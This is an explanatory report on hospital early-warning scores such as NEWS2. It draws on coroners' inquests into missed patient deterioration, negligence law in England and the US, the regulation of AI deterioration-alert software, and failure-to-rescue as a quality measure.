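A multicentre Korean trial may provide better evidence on alerts. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes its stepped-wedge design, a staggered rollout like Kaiser's but with the order randomised throughout. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a Korean medical AI company, so independent analysis of the results would be valuable.

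A smaller trial in London separates the effect of alerts from the effect of closer monitoring. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a plan to fit 200 patients on surgical wards with sensors that continuously measure pulse, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Staff will receive alerts for a randomly chosen half of them. The trial is too small to show whether alerts save lives, but it could show whether nurses and doctors act sooner when they receive one.

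## Inquests, lawsuits and responsibility for missed deterioration

When a ward patient dies unexpectedly, the observation chart is often the best evidence of what staff knew and when. It shows when the patient reached a trigger, and the hospital's policy sets out the required response. Investigators can then search the notes for the call, the visit and the next set of observations. Without a score, it is easier to dispute whether a pulse of 112 should have caused concern.

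The chart is weaker evidence of whether the readings were accurate. Swansea Bay University Health Board, in Wales, has explained that its staff write oxygen readings on the NEWS chart and that its saturation monitors don't produce print-outs. If a nurse chose the most reassuring number on a changing display, an inquest would have no print-out to check it against.

### What coroners found

In England and Wales, coroners hold inquests to establish who died, and when, where and how. They cannot decide whether anyone is legally liable, but they can find that neglect contributed to a death. Neglect here means a gross failure to provide basic care to someone who depended on it.

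Since 2013, coroners have also had a duty to write a Prevention of Future Deaths report when they see a continuing risk. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* explains that the risk need not have caused the death under investigation, and that the coroner raises a concern without having to recommend a remedy. The organisation that receives the report has 56 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing.

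#### A trigger that nobody acted on

Alan Horrocks, aged 72, was in Bradford Royal Infirmary with encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, when he deteriorated in March 2025. The coroner, Merchant (2025), in *Alan Horrocks*, was concerned that staff had not carried out overnight observations as the rules required and had recorded no reason. Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust (2025) gave a more detailed timeline in its reply. The last row of this table comes from the coroner's report:

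| Time | Score | Response required under NEWS2 | What staff did |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 9 p.m. | 5 | Urgent assessment and hourly observations | Nothing until 6 a.m. |
| 6 a.m. | 8 | Emergency assessment and continuous monitoring | A nurse told the doctors, and he had an examination and treatment |
| Shortly before noon | 12 | Emergency assessment and continuous monitoring | Doctors reviewed him and moved him to intensive care |

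Staff therefore missed eight sets of hourly observations. The trust considers the response at 6 a.m. appropriate. Merchant does not mention the score of 8 and concluded that staff recognised the decline only around midday. If the trust's timeline is right, the missed observations are only part of the problem, because that score should also have brought a team with critical care skills.

The hospital's first investigation reported that the ward had opened six extra beds without extra staff, but the trust corrected this in its reply. The ward normally had five nurses for 27 patients and that night had six for 33, so each nurse had about the same number of patients as usual.

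The trust retrained staff on NEWS. Retraining helps people who do not know the rule, but the electronic record already displayed it. The trust also began auditing ten charts a week, and by December the audit had found no more omissions. The reply does not make clear whether the auditors counted late observations as well as missing ones. If they did, that would be an unusually good record.

Staff at a hospital in Harlow, Essex, also failed to escalate when Barbara O'Brien, aged 71, got worse. She had come in with pneumonia, and the hospital had put her risk of dying from it at only 3%. According to *Coroner probes Harlow hospital death*, by her family's solicitors, Attwaters Jameson Hill, staff did not note that her blood oxygen was getting worse, or call a senior nurse or doctor as NEWS required.

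#### A score that staff lowered

Della Calvey, aged 78, collapsed at home in Wales in January 2025 with an infection that antibiotics had not cleared. Her NEWS was 5. The paramedic and staff at the centre that directs patients to hospitals agreed to treat it as 3 because she had COPD, although nobody knew her usual oxygen saturation. The coroner, Saunders (2026), wrote in *Della Calvey* that a score of 5 would have required admission to an acute hospital. Calvey stayed at home, with advice to consult her GP, and died of sepsis six days later. Saunders heard that staff often lowered scores this way and called it unsafe to do so for every patient with COPD.

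The two organisations gave different answers. Aneurin Bevan University Health Board (2026) now allows only a qualified nurse to adjust the score, with a written reason, and only if the patient has documented hypercapnic respiratory failure or a known low baseline. Welsh Ambulance Service NHS Trust (2026) would not support routine downgrading, but it described NEWS2's second oxygen scale as suitable for patients at risk of hypercapnic failure because of COPD. The Royal College of Physicians requires a blood gas test to confirm the failure before that scale is used, so the ambulance service's answer could allow the same mistake.

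The ambulance service also found that Calvey's second score, a 4, had looked like an improvement only because nobody had taken her temperature again. A single point for fever would have brought the total back to 5. The service is changing its software to prevent it from calculating a score from an incomplete set of observations.

#### A high score that did not lead to intensive care

David Lodge, who was 40 and had a learning disability, lived with his father. A relative found him beside his father's body up to four days after his father died. At Hull Royal Infirmary his NEWS2 score stayed at 8 or 9 for hours. Doctors treated him for dehydration and consulted intensive care specialists, but nobody examined his chest or moved him to intensive care. He died of pneumonia the next morning, in January 2022.

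The coroner in *David Lodge* (Steele, 2024) concluded that neglect had contributed to the death. He was concerned that the hospital did not escalate scores above 7 appropriately, and that staff had not followed a recommendation to repeat observations every 30 minutes. The emergency doctors had asked for specialist advice, so the problem was partly a failure to respond. The case also illustrates how a plausible explanation for a high score, here dehydration, can keep staff from looking for another.

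Steele criticised the hospital for not investigating Lodge's death. Hull University Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust (2025) replied that it had not declared a serious incident because it did not think its care had caused harm. That reasoning is circular, since an investigation is how a hospital would find out whether it had. The CQC (2025), which regulates care in England, first heard of the death almost three years later, from the coroner's report.

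The trust has since put a doctor on every emergency department shift to respond to escalations, and uses Lodge's case in simulation training. Its new policy requires more frequent observations when relatives are worried or staff have a gut feeling, even if the NEWS2 score is normal.

#### Wrong readings and the wrong chart

A recording error can prevent a trigger. Ethan Hanson, aged eight, went to a Warwickshire hospital with abdominal pain in April 2025. According to Lee (2026, *Ethan Hanson*), staff made a transposition error when recording his temperature and oxygen saturation. The correct temperature would have led to a review by a senior doctor, but the hospital sent him home, and he died of sepsis from a burst appendix. Lee was concerned that no software checked the entries. If staff swapped the two numbers, a basic check would have caught the error, because a body temperature of 97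 °C is impossible.

The Royal Stoke University Hospital used the early-warning score for pregnant women only in its maternity department when Dhananji Dona, who was pregnant and had sepsis, came to its emergency department in 2024. Serrano (2026), in *Dhananji Dona*, found that this delayed her treatment, that neglect contributed to her death and that she would have survived with earlier care. Stoke Nub News' *Hospital action to improve sepsis detection in Stoke-on-Trent affected by system update* reports that a delayed system update then affected the hospital's plan to introduce the score elsewhere.

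#### Scores that reassured staff

A falling score can be misleading. Care home staff recorded a NEWS2 of 7 for Geoffrey Whatling in April 2023 and rang 111, the NHS line for non-emergencies. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Geoffrey Whatling* records that his score later fell to 6 and then 5 before rising to 9 or 10, when staff called an ambulance. He died in hospital about two weeks later.

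An unchanged score can be misleading too. HSIB, then England's healthcare safety investigator, received a report of a COVID-19 patient whose oxygen saturation fell sharply within half an hour while the NEWS2 score stayed the same. Staff needed to escalate care without a new trigger, and did so late. The score can stay the same because every saturation of 91% or less scores 3 on the ordinary scale, so a fall from 91% to 80% does not raise it.

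### How often coroners write these reports, and what follows

No study appears to have counted the coroners' reports that concern early-warning scores. Two annual reviews by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, *Prevention of future deaths reports in inquests* (2025) and *Future Death Reports 2026* (2026), cover 139 reports about acute hospital care in 2024 and 142 in 2025, but these include every kind of concern. *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England* (Donaldson, Panesar and Darzi, 2014) gives a better idea of the share. It classified 2,010 deaths that staff had reported as safety incidents and attributed 35% to mismanaged deterioration, the largest category. Hospitals do not report every such death, so the true share could be different.

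Many organisations have not replied to coroners, or their replies have not been published. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* found a response rate of 47% for reports about opioids. The Chief Coroner now publishes a list of organisations that miss the deadline. It is unknown whether the reports prevent deaths. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), a review of reports on mental health, points to a shortage of evidence.

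Some hospitals respond with more than training. After a coroner criticised staff at Southmead Hospital in Bristol for not acting on the NEWS scores of Madeleine Lawrence, a student who died of sepsis, the trust set up a team of 22 nurses to support wards day and night, according to RCNi's *Sepsis death*. The team seems more likely to help than another reminder to staff, because it gives ward nurses someone to call.

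### How one death changed the charts in New South Wales

Vanessa Anderson, aged 16, died at Royal North Shore Hospital in Sydney in November 2005, two days after a golf ball fractured her skull. In January 2008 the deputy state coroner, Carl Milovanovich, found that opioid painkillers had stopped her breathing after a long series of errors, and he called for a wider inquiry into the state's hospitals.

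The government appointed the barrister Peter Garling to lead one. His report, published that November, made 139 recommendations, including a statewide system for recognising and treating patients who are getting worse. In 2010 the state introduced Between the Flags, named after the flags that mark safe swimming areas on Australian beaches. Its standard charts have coloured zones for each vital sign. A reading in the yellow zone calls for a clinical review within 30 minutes, and one in the red zone requires an immediate call to the response team.

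The charts use single criteria, which suit a danger like the one Anderson faced. Opioids can slow a patient's breathing while other signs stay fairly normal, so a total score might rise too little to trigger a response. The coloured zones help only if someone counts the patient's breaths during the night.

### Scores in negligence claims

In England, someone suing for negligence has to prove that the care fell below a standard that a responsible body of professionals would accept, and that better care would probably have prevented the harm. Ignoring an escalation protocol is good evidence of substandard care, but staff can answer it by showing they had a sound reason. Following the protocol is not a complete defence. A nurse who leaves a grey, breathless patient alone because his score is 3 may still be negligent, particularly as the Royal College of Physicians tells staff to escalate whenever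 they are concerned.

Proving that the failure caused the harm is often harder, as the coroners' findings suggest:

| Patient | Would better care have prevented the death? |
|---|---|
| Alan Horrocks | Probably not |
| Della Calvey | The coroner could not say that it probably would |
| David Lodge | Neglect contributed to the death |
| Dhananji Dona | Yes |

These findings do not bind a civil court, but a family with evidence like that in the Horrocks case would struggle to win damages for the death, even if the breach of protocol was clear.

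The leading English case on this point, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), concerned a failure to respond, although no score was involved. In 1984 a nurse twice called a doctor about Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old with breathing difficulties. No doctor came, and he had a cardiac arrest that caused severe brain damage. The health authority accepted that a doctor should have come. The family still lost because the doctor said she would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come, and the House of Lords found that a responsible doctor could have made that choice.

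Claims involving scores raise the same difficulty. RWK Goodman's *Ali Cloak acts for family bereaved by avoidable sepsis death* describes a man who arrived at hospital with an early-warning score of 10 and had a cardiac arrest before staff could transfer him to critical care. The trust's own investigation acknowledged failures but did not expressly accept that they had contributed to his death. JMW's *How sepsis screening tools in hospitals can save lives* describes a case in which nurses used NEWS2 incorrectly for a young child, which delayed a review by senior doctors. The firm believes the child would otherwise have survived. Both accounts come from claimants' solicitors.

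American courts generally let a jury consider a hospital's own rules as evidence of proper care, but do not treat a breach as proof of negligence. The best-known example is *Darling v Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. An 18-year-old football player lost part of his leg after a doctor put it in a cast that was too tight. The court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because the jury could have found that nurses did not check his circulation often enough, or did not alert someone above the doctor when he failed to act. Modern escalation policies explicitly require staff to alert someone more senior when a doctor does not act.

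A hospital can create evidence against itself by promising more than its staff can do. A lower standard that staff can meet every night may be safer for patients, and easier to defend, than a requirement for hourly observations that mostly aren't done.

### Electronic indices and the regulator

No published English or American judgment appears to have been decided on the basis of an electronic deterioration index. Most claims settle privately, so there may have been disputes that were never made public. Coroners have so far been more concerned about missing software than about faulty predictions. Besides the Hanson case, a report reproduced by InquestIQ criticises Whipps Cross Hospital in London because its emergency department had no electronic system to alert supervisors to high NEWS scores.

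When such a case comes to court, the software's logs will probably be important evidence. They could show that a patient's score was above the trigger for hours and that nobody opened the alert, which would look damning in hindsight. The hospital could reply that most alerts are false, as the Minnesota study of Epic's index found. That defence is reasonable for a nurse who missed one alert, but weaker for the managers who chose the trigger.

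In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026, treats software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device. A clinician who has to act within minutes has little time to review the basis for an alarm and may simply accept it.

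The guidance is not legally binding, but it seems meant to cover alerts that summon a response team. The Rothman Index and eCART both have the agency's clearance. Epic's index does not appear to have it, although hospitals use it for the same purpose and its weights are secret. Its status may depend partly on whether Epic presents it as information for clinicians to consider or as an alarm.

### Who is responsible

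People and organisations should be held responsible for what they could have controlled. A nurse can take the observations, report a trigger and call again if nobody comes, but cannot reasonably be held responsible for a doctor who stays away. Nurses may also lack the training to interpret a score. After Roxanne Brown died in a mental health hospital where staff had not followed the rules for an early-warning score, the coroner planned to write to the nursing regulator about the training of mental health nurses, according to Doughty Street Chambers.

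Doctors become responsible once they know about the patient. They may decide against intensive care, but they should examine the patient first and record their reasons. The hospital is responsible for staffing, choosing the chart and making a response team available, none of which a nurse can change during a shift. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Philip Unwin* (2025), a coroner's report, raises the concern that an emergency department's resuscitation area lacked the staffing that national guidance required, although the hospital's own investigation had recommended a named nurse for each patient. In England, the NHS trust normally pays the damages rather than the individual employee. In the United States, patients often sue doctors and hospitals separately, since many doctors are not hospital employees.

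A vendor should answer for software that miscalculates a score, fails to send an alert or performs worse than the company claimed. Clearance through the Food and Drug Administration's usual route does not generally protect a manufacturer from lawsuits under state law. But hospitals choose their own triggers for Epic's index. If a patient deteriorates at a score of 60 in a hospital that sends alerts only at 68, the software may have worked as the company described. Hospitals have a good reason to demand access to the index's weights in the contract, because a fault in the software is harder to prove when the weights are secret.

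### Failure to rescue as a quality measure

Inquests and lawsuits examine one patient at a time. Failure to rescue, a measure that Jeffrey Silber and colleagues introduced in 1992, compares whole hospitals:

*Failure-to-rescue rate = deaths among patients with a complication ÷ all patients with a complication*

If 100 surgical patients develop complications such as pneumonia, sepsis or serious bleeding, and 15 of them die, the rate is 15%. The idea is that complications depend heavily on how ill patients were to begin with, whereas survival depends more on how quickly staff recognise and treat the complication.

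Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick supported this idea in *Variation in Hospital Mortality Associated with Inpatient Surgery* (2009). American hospitals with very high and very low surgical death rates had similar rates of major complications, 18.2% and 16.2%. But 21.4% of patients with major complications died in the high-mortality hospitals, compared with 12.5% in the low-mortality hospitals.

The measure depends on how carefully hospitals record complications. Suppose two hospitals each have 20 deaths after 1,000 operations. If one records 100 complications, its rate is 20%. If the other also records minor complications, for a total of 200, its rate is 10%. Some versions reduce the problem by assuming that everyone who died had a complication. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, has adopted a version that adjusts for patients' risk and counts deaths within 30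 days of surgery, so a hospital cannot improve its result by discharging dying patients.

A high rate is a reason to examine how a hospital escalates care, but it does not prove that staff missed triggers. Some patients die despite a prompt response, and others have a ceiling of care. The measure also leaves out most medical patients, including those like Alan Horrocks.

### Whether fear of blame drives calls

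Clinicians have some reason to fear blame. In 2015 an English jury convicted a doctor and a nurse of manslaughter after six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital. Such prosecutions are rare, but this one alarmed many NHS staff, especially when the doctor lost her licence. The Court of Appeal restored it in 2018.

Coroners in these cases criticised the hospitals for doing too little, and none criticised anyone for calling unnecessarily. This is partly because an inquest begins with a death. At worst, a needless call takes an outreach nurse away from another patient, and if that patient died, nobody would connect the death with the call. A nurse who reads these reports could sensibly conclude that it is safest to call about every score of 5. The interviews with London nurses and the calls that Ede and colleagues observed confirm that some staff call to protect themselves.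 But staff in Nottingham called so rarely at a score of 5 that fear of blame cannot be the main influence on most decisions there.

Defenders of written triggers rightly reply that the rule protects the nurse who calls, because a junior nurse can tell an irritated registrar that the policy required the call. The protection is weaker when a nurse is worried about a patient with a low score. Hull's new policy is meant to extend it by recognising gut feelings and directing staff to the consultant in charge if the first doctor does not respond.

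Staff who decide not to call the rapid response team need protection as well, or they will have little reason to use their judgement. A note written at the time, giving the reason and when to reassess the patient, is probably their best protection. It helps an investigator distinguish a reasonable decision that turned out badly from a trigger that nobody noticed, though it would not have saved Della Calvey's carers from criticism, because their reason was poor.

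A hospital could test how much fear of blame affects calls by comparing those made before and after an inquest that criticised it. If staff called more often at a score of 5 but a smaller share of those calls led to treatment, many of the extra calls would probably be defensive. If calls rose and the share held steady, the inquest would have prompted calls that patients needed. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.
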